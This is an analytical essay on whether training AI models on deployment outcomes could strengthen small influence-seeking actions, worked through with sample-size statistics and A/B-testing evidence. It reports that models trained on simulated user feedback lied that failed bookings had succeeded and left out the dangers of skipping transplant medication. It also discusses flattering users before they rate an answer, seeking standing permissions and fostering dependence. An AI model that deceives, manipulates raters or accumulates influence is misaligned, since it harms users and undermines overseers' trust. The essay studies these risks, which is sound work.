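# Can deployment data reveal small effects of AI influence? Sample size, noise and learning from outcomes at scale

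## Training on deployment outcomes and the question of small influence effects

Developers increasingly train AI models on records of what happened after release, such as whether a user accepted an answer, came back the next day, or finished a task. This training makes a model repeat whatever raised the recorded outcome, including behavior nobody planned. This could include actions that give the system more influence over people, money, permissions or its own future use. If such actions raise the recorded outcome slightly, training could make them more common. Whether it does depends largely on whether the small difference stands out from all the other variation in outcomes.

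### A coding assistant that learns from kept edits

Suppose a programmer asks an AI coding assistant for a change, the assistant writes it, and an hour later the company checks whether the edit is still in the code. An *episode* runs from the request to that check. The *outcome signal* is what the company records at the end of the episode, here 1 if the edit was kept and 0 if it was discarded. The *reward* is the number used in training, which in this example is the same as the outcome signal. The *policy* is the trained model, viewed as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For example, when a test fails, the model might rewrite the function in 70% of episodes, ask a question in 20% and change the test in 10%.

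*Reinforcement learning* adjusts those probabilities. The model acts and receives rewards, and the training procedure changes the model's internal numbers so that well-rewarded actions become more probable. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the method works on whole responses, whereas simpler fine-tuning teaches the next word, and that it pushes a model away from bad responses as well as towards good ones. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that in the basic version, the policy gradient, each action gains probability in proportion to the reward that follows it. The essay also defines an episode more precisely, as the set of actions that share a reward, so an episode need not be a single conversation.

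Cursor, which makes a code editor, already trains a commercial model on its users' responses, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The more familiar practice is to freeze a model before release and retrain it later in a separate step. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a very simple outcome signal for a code-completion plugin, in which a suggestion counts as accepted if the user presses Tab within ten seconds and as rejected otherwise.

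### What counts as acquiring influence

An *influence-acquiring action* is one that leaves the system with more sway over people, resources, permissions or its own future use. The coding assistant might ask for standing permission to run commands without confirmation. It might also add itself as the project's default reviewer, or write code that is harder to maintain without its help.

Ordinary good work also brings a programmer back, so in a loose sense all helpfulness gains influence. To separate influence from ordinary helpfulness, one has to compare the action with an alternative in the same situation. Suppose programmers keep 60.5% of edits when the assistant has asked for standing permission, and would have kept 60.0% in the same situations had it not asked. The difference, half a percentage point or 0.005, is the *influence effect*, written δ. It includes every route from the action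 to the outcome. If permission to run tests leads to better code, and programmers keep more edits as a result, that increase counts too.

Auto-induced distributional shift, a change that a system causes in its own data, can be harmful or beneficial. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a system that recommends articles and is scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by predicting better, or by changing its audience into people whose clicks are easier to predict. They call the second method a kind of cheating in news recommendation, but they consider the shift good when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it warns of.

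The definition also doesn't require the system to intend anything. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) separates incentives from intent. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training, whereas intent requires something like reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves an objective. The outcome record is the same whether an assistant asks for permission out of trained habit or as part of a plan. The only question here is whether the action is associated with higher reward in that record, and whether training learns this association.

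### Noise, averages and fair comparisons

The *mean* is the average. If programmers keep 60% of edits, the mean of the ones and zeros is 0.6. The *standard deviation* measures how far single outcomes typically lie from the mean, and for this signal it is √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.49. When the variation comes from causes other than the action, such as hard tasks, vague requests or a programmer changing their mind, its standard deviation is called the *noise*, written σ. In the example, the noise is nearly a hundred times the influence effect.

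Averaging makes small effects easier to detect because averages vary much less than single cases. The *standard error* is the typical distance between a sample's average and the true mean, and it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives the example of blood sugar in 36 people, with a mean of 106 and a standard deviation of 30. The standard error is 30/6 = 5. Measuring more people would make the average more precise without reducing the variation between individuals. For the coding assistant, if 100 episodes with the request for permission are compared with 100 without, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.07, fourteen times the effect. With a million episodes on each side, the standard error falls to about 0.0007, a seventh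 of the effect.

However, more episodes do not correct for *confounding*, which occurs when a common cause drives both the action and the outcome. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, gives the example that people who carry cigarette lighters have more strokes because they are more likely to smoke. Similarly, the assistant may ask for standing permission mostly in large, tidy projects, where experienced programmers write clear requests and keep most edits whether or not it asks. Asking would then be associated with success even if it had no effect, and a billion episodes would only measure that misleading association more precisely.

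A *randomised comparison* solves this problem by letting chance alone decide who gets which treatment. *Mendelian Randomisation* notes that in a large sample this should even out all other factors, including unknown ones. Technology companies constantly run such comparisons, which they call A/B tests. A model that picks its actions by probability also randomises a little, since in the same situation it will sometimes ask for permission and sometimes not, but this does not randomise its actions across different situations.

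### Where the worry comes from

The concern that training might favour influence is older than training on deployment data. *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes machine learning as a search through many policies that keeps the ones that score well. Christiano argued that some of those policies might seek influence, and that they would score well too, because performing well is a good way for a system to obtain influence. One reason for his concern was that very many goals lead to influence-seeking, while the goal developers intend is a narrow target. He was somewhat reassured that training modifies successful policies gradually, so it may reach roughly the right behaviour before influence-seeking is sophisticated enough to improve a policy's score. But once a policy has that sophistication, he thought, slightly more influence-seeking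 could improve its score just as much as a slightly better grasp of the intended goal. He did not know how often the search would find such policies, though he thought it very plausible that it would happen by default. He called attempts to suppress influence-seeking "immune systems" and argued that they work only while the suppressor knows more than the influence-seeker.

Carl Shulman complained in a comment on Christiano's essay that a press account had misread "influence" as social influence, when the essay was about systems that tend to grow in power and numbers and that spread unless someone weeds them out. The essay also describes systems gaining influence because they score well, whereas the argument about deployment outcomes requires single actions to score well because they exert influence. The second claim is narrower, and one can at least try to measure the effect.

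The *behavioral selection model*, which Redwood Research builds on in its essay, connects the two. It describes training as selecting among cognitive patterns, which are any computations inside the model that affect what the model does. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it produces causes training to strengthen it. To predict which patterns will drive a deployed system, one draws a causal graph from actions through reward to the pattern's influence on later behaviour, and identifies the patterns that contribute most to their own selection. Three kinds do equally well on this test: patterns that aim at reward or at being selected, patterns that aim at selection as a means to some long-term goal, and patchworks of habits that happen to fit the training tasks. All three can produce the same behaviour in training but quite different behaviour afterwards.

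The patchwork is enough for the present question. A habit of asking for standing permission in large projects would become more common if it were rewarded, even with no goal behind it. The essay uses "influence-seeker" for a pattern that values its own influence over the AI's behaviour. An AI can take actions that acquire influence without having such a pattern, and such a pattern might avoid conspicuous attempts to gain permissions altogether.

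When a system keeps learning after release, applying the model means choosing a moment in deployment, asking which patterns have influence then, and tracing the causes of selection up to that moment. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post, treats deployment as another training phase, whose objective is doing well at the system's job. It compares this to human work, where rewarding someone for billable hours can make them less honest about their time, and sales work often makes people better at manipulating others. On this account, how far a system drifts depends on how far its updates can move it from the version that developers tested. The analogies make drift plausible but don't show how large it would be, and a salesperson gets much clearer feedback than a system would get from an effect of half a percentage point.

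### The argument in five premises

Put together, the case that deployment training will strengthen influence-acquiring actions runs as follows.

1. Some actions gain influence for the system and so raise an outcome that the company measures.
2. The policy takes those actions in some episodes and not in other, similar ones.
3. The company records the outcome and credits it to the episode in which the action occurred.
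4. There are enough independent episodes for the difference to exceed the noise.
5. The training rule turns the difference into more of the action, despite pressures in the other direction.

If all five hold, influence-acquiring actions become more common without anyone having wanted them. Each can fail separately.

Influencing users may not improve the outcome an AI is trained on. Kohavi, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, report that about two-thirds of promising product ideas at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft failed to improve the measure they targeted, and 80–90% failed in well-optimised areas such as search. A plausible explanation of why an action should improve an outcome is therefore weak evidence that it does. Whether training favours influence also depends on the signal used. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined replies that make a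 judgement for the user, for instance by answering a question of values that the user had deferred to the AI. Raw user feedback seemed to favour such replies. The researchers then generated sets of replies and kept the one scored highest by a preference model, which is trained to predict what people like. This stronger selection showed no strong preference for disempowering replies. They caution that a preference model based on momentary satisfaction may still fail to reduce the behaviour reliably.

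Training can learn the effect of an action only if the policy sometimes takes it and sometimes doesn't. The *action share*, *p*, is the fraction of episodes in which the policy takes the action. At *p* = 0, training has no examples of the action to reinforce, however large its effect would have been. At *p* = 1, there are no episodes without the action for comparison. The choice also has to vary within the same kind of situation, because if the policy takes the action in some situations and not in others, differences between those situations can confound the comparison.

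In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned manipulation and deception. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. An effect limited to one user in fifty is fifty times smaller when averaged over all users, but a policy that can tell the users apart does not have to learn from that average. The simulated users were designed to be gameable, so the experiment does not show how large such effects are among real users.

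Many people find the argument compelling at a billion users, because a comparison that large can detect very small effects. Suppose each user contributes one episode and the assistant asks for standing permission in 1% of them. The standard error of the comparison is then about 0.00016, so an effect of 0.05 percentage points would be three times the standard error. Nobody reading transcripts would notice a difference that small. Companies already look for small effects on purpose, and Kohavi and colleagues describe experiments that commonly include over a million users each, since missing a 0.5% loss of revenue would cost tens of millions of dollars. Training could pick up small effects inadvertently, for every habit the model has. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which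 most users who push back against a refusal have legitimate reasons, so a model that learns from their satisfaction refuses a little less after each of thousands of conversations, without anyone attacking it.

Those who expect noise to hide small influence effects reply that a model learns from successive batches and changes between them, so it never learns from a billion users at once. Jackson and colleagues call their objective noisy and say that it takes large batches to see progress, even though they are trying to improve something as central as whether users keep the code. Many episodes also come from the same people and projects, so they carry less information than their number suggests. Safety training, users who dislike being asked for permissions, and larger rewards for doing the task better could also outweigh the small push from an influence effect.

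The other half of the sceptical case is that the benefits of influence may come too late for training to reward them. Standing permission may pay off over weeks, in work that the programmer would otherwise have done alone, while the reward depends on today's edit. Krueger and colleagues tested a learner with this kind of delayed gain. It had to predict two quantities, and a bad guess about one made the other easier to predict at the next step. Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusted the learner after each step's error, ignored the delayed gain. The researchers then added an outer loop that ran several learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst with copies of the best. With this loop, the learners often began to make the bad guess for the sake of the later gain. An incentive that has no visible effect under step-by-step training can therefore change behaviour when learners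 are compared over a longer period. Any company that compares versions of its model over several weeks, and builds on the one with the best retention, is running a similar outer loop by hand.

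## How many episodes a small effect requires

An effect of half a percentage point can't be distinguished from noise with 100 episodes on each side of the comparison, but it is clear with a million. Web companies that run A/B tests use a simple formula to calculate how many observations they need. Its inputs are the size of the effect, the size of the noise, and how often the experimenter will accept a wrong answer.

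### Two groups of equal size

Suppose the coding assistant is randomly assigned to ask for standing permission in *n* episodes and not to ask in another *n*. Each group's average has a standard error of σ/√n. The difference between the two averages includes the error in both, so its standard error is larger, σ√(2/n). The observed difference divided by this standard error is the *t-statistic*.

Even if asking has no effect, the two averages will almost never be equal. By convention, experimenters count a difference as real only when the t-statistic is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens 5% of the time when there is no effect. This 5% false alarm rate is called the significance level. Experimenters who use this threshold can still miss real effects. If the true effect were 1.96 standard errors, the observed difference would fall short of the threshold half the time.

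*Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and experimenters usually aim for 80%. Errors in a large average follow a bell curve, and a value drawn from a bell curve lies more than 0.84 standard errors below the centre 20% of the time. For 80% power, then, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

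Solving for *n* gives the number of episodes in each group:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ² ≈ 16σ²/δ² = 16/d²

Here *d* is the *standardised effect*, the influence effect divided by the noise. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, derive the formula the same way and round 15.68 up to 16. They add that an effect is detectable with 80% power when it is 2.8 times the standard error.

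For the coding assistant, σ² is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and δ is 0.005, so each group needs 16 × 0.24/0.000025, or about 154,000 episodes. That is a modest number for a popular product. But the formula divides by δ², so an effect a tenth as large needs a hundred times as many episodes.

*Variance and significance in large-scale online services*, a post by Najmi on an unofficial blog by Google data scientists, uses the difference in height between American men and women as a comparison. That difference is about 1.67 standard deviations, and eight men and eight women are enough to detect it with 90% power. Social scientists traditionally call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small, and by the formula, detecting one requires 400 people per group. The coding assistant's effect is about 0.01 standard deviations.

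The two conventions affect the required number of episodes much less than the size of the effect does. Raising the power from 80% to 90% takes about a third more data. Power falls gradually below the required number. With a quarter of the episodes, the true effect is 1.4 standard errors instead of 2.8, and the test still detects it 29% of the time.

### When the policy seldom takes the action

An experimenter can split the traffic evenly, which keeps the total sample as small as possible (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023, *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*). A deployed policy instead takes an action as often as its training has made it likely to, and it might ask for standing permission in one episode in a thousand.

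Let *N* be the total number of episodes and *p* the action share. There are then *pN* episodes with the action and (1 − *p*)*N* without it. Athey, Bickel and colleagues (2021), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, give the variance of the difference for groups of unequal size. If both groups are equally noisy, it is (σ²/p + σ²/(1 − p))/N, which simplifies to σ²/(Np(1 − p)). The *expected t-statistic* is the true effect divided by the square root of this variance:

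expected t = d√(Np(1 − p))

Setting it to 2.8 and solving for the total gives

N ≈ 7.85/(p(1 − p)d²)

With *d* = 0.01 and *p* = 1/1,000, the total is about 79 million episodes. With an even split it would be about 314,000.

Only about 79,000 of the 79 million episodes contain the action, half as many as each group would need under an even split. Fewer are enough because the other group has tens of millions of episodes, so its average is known almost exactly and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the rare episodes. At any small action share, detecting an effect takes about 7.85/d² examples of the action, and the total is the number of episodes the policy must run to produce them. The formula is symmetric, so if the assistant asked for permission in 99.9% of episodes, the episodes without a request would be the scarce ones and the total would again be 79 million.

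| Standardised effect *d* | Change in kept edits (percentage points) | Per group, even split | Total, action in 1% of episodes | Total, action in 0.1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 1,600 | 79,000 | 790,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 160,000 | 7.9 million | 79 million |
| 0.001 | 0.049 | 16 million | 790 million | 7.9 billion |
| 0.0001 | 0.0049 | 1.6 billion | 79 billion | 790 billion |

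These numbers assume that every episode is an independent observation, so repeated episodes from the same programmers push the true requirements higher.

The rare-action totals also assume that the company compares individual episodes with and without the action. If a company instead compares two versions of its model, one that asks for permission in 0.1% of episodes and one that never asks, the versions do the same thing in the other 99.9% of episodes, which add noise but no difference. *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this dilution at the search engine Bing, where a 10% improvement in a segment with 1% of the traffic is only about a 0.1% improvement overall. For the assistant, dilution shrinks *d* from 0.01 to 0.00001, so each version would need 160 billion episodes. A company that keeps whichever version has the best retention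 would therefore almost never be selecting for one rare habit, unless the habit had a very large effect on those few episodes.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

Many outcome signals have only two values, such as kept or discarded, returned or left, and bought or did not buy. If a fraction *q* of episodes end in a yes, the variance is *q*(1 − *q*), so the noise (the standard deviation) depends only on *q*. Its maximum is 0.5, at *q* = 50%.

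Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer analyze an A/B test that a marketing site published with a headline about a 337% rise in conversions. On the original page, 3 of 82 visitors became customers, and on the new one, 12 of 75 did. With a base rate of 3.7%, the variance is 0.0356. A 10% relative improvement, which would be a very good result for a single change, is 0.37 percentage points. By the formula, detecting it requires 41,642 visitors per version. With about 80 visitors per version, the test had 3% power to detect such an improvement, and a test with so little power exaggerates any effect it detects.

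As an outcome becomes rarer, its standard deviation shrinks, but more slowly than its mean. A change of a fixed absolute size therefore becomes easier to detect, while a change of a fixed percentage becomes harder. Najmi measures noise relative to the mean with the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation divided by the mean, which for a yes-or-no outcome with probability q is √((1 − q)/q). If 5% of visits to a news site end in a comment, the coefficient is 4.36, compared with 0.047 for women's heights. By the sample-size formula, detecting a 1% change in average height would take about 350 women per group, while detecting a 1% change in the rate of comments would take about 3 million visits per group.

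Suppose that asking for standing permission multiplies the success rate by the same factor whichever outcome the company records. In the running example, that factor is 60.5/60, a relative gain of 0.83%. Each group then needs about 154,000 episodes if the company records kept edits, which have a base rate of 60%, and about 23 million if it records purchases of a paid plan, which have a base rate of 1%.

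Rare signals are also often the most important to a company. Najmi points out that serving one more user costs an online service very little, so it can give most of its product away and earn its money from rare events. He calls such services "data-rich but information-poor".

### Outcomes with a few very large values

Money and time are harder to analyze than yes-or-no outcomes. Most users spend nothing and a few spend a great deal, so the distribution has a long tail on one side. *Skewness* measures this lopsidedness. It is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation, and it is zero for a bell curve. The threshold of 1.96 is only correct if the average behaves like a draw from a bell curve, and for skewed outcomes that takes more data than textbooks tend to suggest, such as one that says 30 observations are usually enough.

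In 2014, Kohavi and colleagues gave a rule of thumb of 355 × s² observations in each group, where *s* is the skewness. This keeps the chance of a false alarm in each direction between 2% and 3%, close to the intended 2.5%. At Bing, the time users took to complete a task had a skewness of 2.1 and needed about 1,550 users, while revenue per user had a skewness of 17.9 and needed 114,000. Capping revenue at $10 per user per week reduced the skewness to about 5 and the requirement to 9,700 users. With the same number of users, the capped measure could detect a change 30% smaller than the uncapped measure could.

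With two equal groups, the rule hardly matters, because both averages are lopsided in the same way and subtracting one from the other cancels the lopsidedness. When an action is rare, the groups are extremely unequal and the lopsidedness no longer cancels. *Beyond Normality* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study with data from a large video platform, derives a minimum sample size for unequal groups. When the outcome has the same distribution in both groups and one group is *k* times the size of the other, its simpler formula makes the minimum total proportional to s²(k − 1)²/k. This is zero for equal groups and roughly proportional to *k* for very unequal ones. For the number of videos each user published, with a skewness of 14.9 and one group five times the size of the other, the more exact formula gave a minimum of 35,042 users, and simulations on the platform's data agreed closely.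 For some other measures, such as the number of virtual gifts that streamers received, the minimum reached hundreds of millions.

A small sample from a long-tailed distribution usually misses the rare large values, so its average tends to be too low and its spread too small. In Gong and colleagues' theorem, this produces too many false positives in which the larger group appears to have the higher average. If an influence-acquiring action is rare and the outcome is something like spending, the test would too often indicate that the action lowers spending, and would be slow to detect an increase.

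For the very small effects at issue here, however, skewness seldom determines how many examples are needed. A rare action with standardised effect *d* needs 7.85/d² examples for adequate power, and 355s² for its average outcome to be approximately normally distributed, where *s* is the skewness. With Bing's revenue skewness of 17.9, the first number is larger whenever *d* is below about 0.008. An experimenter with enough data to detect an effect of 0.001 standard deviations therefore has far more than the rule of thumb for skewness requires.

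Long tails make small effects harder to detect mainly by increasing σ. *Variance Reduction for Heavy-Tailed Monetization Metrics in Ranking Experiments via Post-Stratification* (2026) reports that the top 0.01% of users account for most of the variance in the value of goods sold. The researchers simulated thousands of tests that compared identical groups, and even with up to 20% of the site's traffic, the test statistics did not follow a bell curve. They concluded that longer experiments or more traffic would not be enough to make such a measure reliable.

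Athey and colleagues show that, without extra assumptions, no method estimates the average effect more precisely than the plain difference between two averages. A method that gives less weight to extreme values can be far more precise if one assumes that the action shifts every outcome by the same amount. But that assumption is doubtful for influence, which might well affect only a few users.

### What advertisers found

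Economists faced all these difficulties at once when they ran experiments on millions of people to measure the influence of online advertising. *Measuring the Effects of Advertising* (Lewis, Rao and Reiley, 2015) works through a hypothetical campaign with numbers close to the medians of 19 retail experiments at Yahoo!.

In the two weeks of the campaign, customers spend $7 each on average, with a standard deviation of $75. The retailer pays 14 cents per customer to show them between 20 and 100 ads, and hopes to raise sales by 5%, or $0.35 per person. At a profit margin of 50%, that would bring in 17.5 cents for every 14 cents spent, a return of 25%. To detect this gain, the retailer has to find a standardised effect of 0.35/75, or 0.0047.

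The economists express the same difficulty using *R²*, the fraction of the variation in sales that the advertising explains. *R²* is p(1 − p)d², where p is the share of customers who see the ads. For two equal groups this is d²/4, which here is 0.0000054. The expected t-statistic is √(N × R²). With two million customers, half of whom see the ads, N × R² is about 11 and the expected t-statistic is 3.30, which gives about 91% power at the 5% level. With 200,000 customers the expected t-statistic is 1.04, and the test would miss a profitable campaign roughly four times out of five. Athey and colleagues put the number of customers needed for 80% power at 1.4 million.

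An R² this small also means that a slight hidden difference between the people who see the ads and those who don't can outweigh the ads' effect, so the economists insist on randomisation. In the coding assistant's case, with *d* = 0.01 and an action share of one in a thousand, asking for permission explains only 0.0000001 of the variation in kept edits, about a fiftieth of what the ads explain in sales.

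The real experiments were as difficult as the hypothetical one. Lewis and Reiley matched 1.6 million customers of a large North American retailer to Yahoo! accounts and showed ads to 81% of them. Sales rose by almost 5% relative to the control group, which would have meant a return of nearly 100%, but the result was not statistically significant, partly because 95% of customers bought nothing in a given week. If the ads had only broken even, the experiment would have had a 21% chance of detecting any effect. A follow-up study used equal groups, which by the formula give the same precision as an 81:19 split with 62% more customers. The researchers also left out people who would never have seen the ads, and used two years of earlier purchases to account for some of the variation between customers. They again estimated a gain of 5%, and this time it was significant, but the margin of error was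 wide.

*The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) reports the same problem across 25 experiments with large retailers and brokerages. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, yet the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. An informative experiment could easily need more than 10 million person-weeks.

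These numbers don't carry over to AI training unchanged, because spending is an unusually noisy signal. Its standard deviation is more than ten times its mean, whereas the standard deviation for kept edits is smaller than the mean. Detecting a 5% relative gain takes about 735,000 customers per group when the outcome is the retailer's sales, but about 4,300 episodes per group when it is kept edits. Training on a frequent signal with few possible values makes small effects easier to learn, including ones the developer would not want the model to learn.

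### How long to wait for the outcome

A company also has to choose how long to track the outcome. It could check the edit after an hour, or count everything the programmer does with the assistant over the next three months. A longer window can capture more of an action's effects, but it also includes more unrelated events that affect the user.

Suppose the window is *T* weeks long and each week's outcome has noise σ, independent of the other weeks. The outcome is the sum over all weeks. Independent errors partly cancel when added, so the noise in the sum is σ√T. If the action raises the outcome by δ₁ in the first week, δ₂ in the second and so on, the expected t-statistic with *n* users in each group is

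√(n/2) × (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T)/(σ√T)

If the gain comes entirely in the first week, extending the window to T weeks adds noise but leaves the total gain unchanged, so the t-statistic falls as 1/√T. In the advertising example with two million customers, it would fall from 3.30 for a two-week window to 1.65 for an eight-week window if the ads had no effect on later sales. If the gain is the same every week, the total gain grows as T and the noise as √T, so the t-statistic rises as √T and the effect becomes easier to detect.

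Most effects would lie between these cases. Lewis and colleagues found that adding a week improves the t-statistic only if that week's gain is more than about half the average gain of the weeks before it. Advertising eventually fails this condition because its weekly gain has to shrink. A constant weekly gain that lasted forever would add up to an infinite total effect, which the economists find implausible. If the total is finite, noise eventually overwhelms it as weeks are added. They call the estimation of long-run effects "a losing proposition" and use windows of one to four weeks, although they admit that any cut-off is a judgement call.

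Acquired influence might not fade in this way. In a footnote, the economists mention the consol, a government bond with no repayment date, which does pay the same amount indefinitely. A standing permission is more like a consol than an advertisement, because it affects every later task until the programmer revokes it. An assistant that has become a project's default reviewer sees each new change without having to ask again. Code that is hard to maintain without the assistant's help stays that way, and the dependence could deepen as more code builds on it.

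How long a gain lasts has to be measured, and in web experiments some gains have lasted while others have faded. Kohavi and colleagues (2014) describe a change to Microsoft's MSN home page that made a link open in a new tab. Clicks per user rose by 8.9% among people who used the link. The gain persisted in a later, larger test, in which many users complained in the first week but few did by the fourth. By contrast, when LinkedIn changed how it suggested people a user might know, clicks rose at first and then dropped back, because each user knows only so many people. A permission that opens up many later tasks may produce a lasting gain, as the MSN link did. If a programmer has only a few permissions worth granting, the gains from asking for more will fade, as they did at LinkedIn.

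However, the MSN users saw the changed link on every visit, so the cause of the gain was repeated each day. A single request for permission has to keep producing gains without being repeated. That is plausible for a setting that stays on until somebody turns it off, but much less plausible for a persuasive remark.

### Users who differ permanently

The noise is rarely independent from one week to the next. Some programmers keep nearly every edit and others discard most of them, week after week. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of independence is "clearly false", since people have buying habits. When users differ permanently, another week of data from the same people repeats much of what the previous week showed.

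*Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) gives the variance of an effect summed over two weeks when a user's outcomes in those weeks have correlation ρ. If both weeks are equally noisy and the gain is the same in each, the t-statistic for two weeks is √(2/(1 + ρ)) times the t-statistic for one. The second week improves it by 41% with no correlation and by 15% with a correlation of 0.5. With perfect correlation there is no improvement, because adding the second week doubles both the gain and the differences between users that obscure it.

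For longer windows, *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (Li and Yu, 2024) gives the width of the confidence interval for a constant effect after *T* days, relative to its width after one day, as √(1/T + ρ(T − 1)/T). Li and Yu checked the formula against experiments at YouTube. If every day had brought fresh users, 14 days would have narrowed the interval by 73%. The interval narrowed by 58% for app crashes, which are largely random, but by only 24% for daily active users, because mostly the same people open YouTube each day. By the formula, those 14 days gave less precision for daily active users than two days of fresh users would have, and even an endless experiment would have narrowed the interval by only about 26%. This is a problem for the argument about influence, because influence over people would be expected to change outcomes like whether users come back.

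The length of the window and the correlation between weeks can greatly change the number of users required. Suppose an action raises the first week's outcome by 0.001 standard deviations, so a one-week window requires 16 million users in each group. The table gives the number required for a 16-week window.

| Correlation between a user's weeks | Gain in the first week only | Same gain every week |
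|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent noise) | 256 million | 1 million |
| 0.5 | 2.2 billion | 8.5 million |
| 1 (permanent differences) | 4.1 billion | 16 million |

A fleeting gain becomes very hard to detect in a long window, however correlated the weekly noise is. Detecting a lasting gain requires at most the original 16 million users, and a sixteenth of that if the noise is independent from week to week.

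Permanent differences are also the easiest kind of noise to remove, because they are visible before the action. If a programmer kept 90% of edits last month, one can compare this month's outcome with 90% instead of with the average of all programmers. *Percent Change Estimation in Large Scale Online Experiments* (2017) corrects daily active users in this way, using data from the seven days before each experiment. One day of the experiment with this correction gave tighter intervals than eight or more days without it. With the correction, a lasting gain that would otherwise be no easier to detect after 16 weeks than after one could become easier to detect every week, provided the remaining noise is close to independent. A training procedure has the same advantage if it compares each outcome with what it would have predicted for that particular user, rather than with the overall average.

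In training, a long window has another drawback that an advertising experiment largely avoids. The advertisers tested one campaign and chose at random who saw it. An assistant may handle several hundred requests from the same programmer in 16 weeks, and if the company computes a single reward at the end, every action shares it, including asking for standing permission. How well the assistant handled all the other requests then adds noise to the estimate of that one action's effect. The company also gets only one outcome for the whole period, whereas a check after each edit would have given it hundreds.

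## How much influence could change a measured outcome

The number of episodes a company needs depends most on the influence effect, δ, and the earlier figure of half a percentage point was an assumption. A standing permission might add more than that to the recorded outcome, or nothing. Judging which values are plausible requires tracing the benefit of influence from when the system gains that influence to the number used in training.

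### From influence to reward

When the coding assistant asks for standing permission, its reward goes up only if the programmer agrees and the permission then improves the assistant's work. Some of that improvement also has to arrive before the company stops recording, and the company has to credit it to the episode in which the assistant asked. The influence effect is therefore a product:

δ = g × B × w × c

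Here *g* is the chance that the action gains influence, and *B* is the total benefit that the influence eventually brings, in units of the outcome signal. A share *w* of this benefit falls inside the outcome window, and the company credits a share *c* of that part to the episode containing the action.

Suppose one programmer in ten grants the permission, so *g* is 0.1. The assistant can then run tests, and the programmer keeps two percentage points more of its edits. Over the next 500 edits, that is ten extra kept edits, so *B* is 10, a large gain from one question. But the company records outcomes only until the end of the day, when the programmer has requested ten of the 500 edits, so *w* is 0.02. It also treats each edit as a separate episode, so nine tenths of the day's improvement is credited to later episodes, where it rewards whatever the assistant did there, and *c* is 0.1.

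The influence effect is 0.1 × 10 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. On average, each request for permission leads to one extra kept edit in the long run, but the reward reflects only 1/500 of that gain. Detecting an effect of this size takes about 960,000 episodes in each group.

This product leaves out the action's immediate harm, which also belongs in δ. If the question irritates one programmer in 300 enough to discard an edit they would have kept, it lowers δ by 0.0033. The total effect is then about −0.0013, and training would discourage asking the question. The episode includes all of the irritation but only 1/500 of the benefit. Short outcome windows therefore work against actions that do a little harm now and bring benefits later.

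The next table compares the request with two other actions, using invented values and the same noise of 0.49.

| Action | *g* | *B* | *w* | *c* | δ | Episodes per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for standing permission | 0.1 | 10 kept edits | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 960,000 |
| Persuade a manager to buy the assistant for the whole team | 0.01 | 20,000 kept edits | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |
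| Flatter the user just before they rate the answer | 0.05 | 1 positive rating | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1,500 |

Persuading the manager brings by far the largest benefit, but the new users' edits count towards those users' own episodes, so training never links them to the persuasion. Flattery brings only one positive rating, but that rating arrives immediately and counts towards the episode in which the flattery occurred. Flattery's influence effect is therefore 25 times that of the permission, and detecting it takes 1/625 as many episodes.

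A company can change *w* and *c* by changing what it rewards. If it credited each request for permission with all the edits kept that day, *c* would rise from 0.1 to 1 and δ from 0.002 to 0.02. If edits succeed or fail independently, the noise would rise only by a factor of √10, so the company would need a tenth as many requests to detect the effect.

### Training on ratings that users can be talked into

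Training therefore most easily rewards influence over the person who gives the rating. Williams and Carroll used simulated users to show how quickly this can happen when the effect is large. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, they trained the model to imitate the highest-rated conversations and avoid the lowest-rated ones. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

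In one task, the model tried to book a restaurant or a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error. Simulated users gave poor ratings when the model told them about the error. They could not see the tool's reply, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. A real customer would discover the failure on arrival, long after giving the rating.

Another task involved influence over what people do. For instance, an undecided user asked whether to skip a dose of medication after an organ transplant, made a choice, and then returned to the same conversation. The researchers designed the simulation so that users who went ahead enjoyed the experience and rated the model's later replies more highly, and the model learned to leave out the dangers. The user's action did raise the reward, but only because its consequences arrived within the conversation, which makes *w* and *c* close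 to 1, whereas a real patient might feel fine that evening and reject the organ months later.

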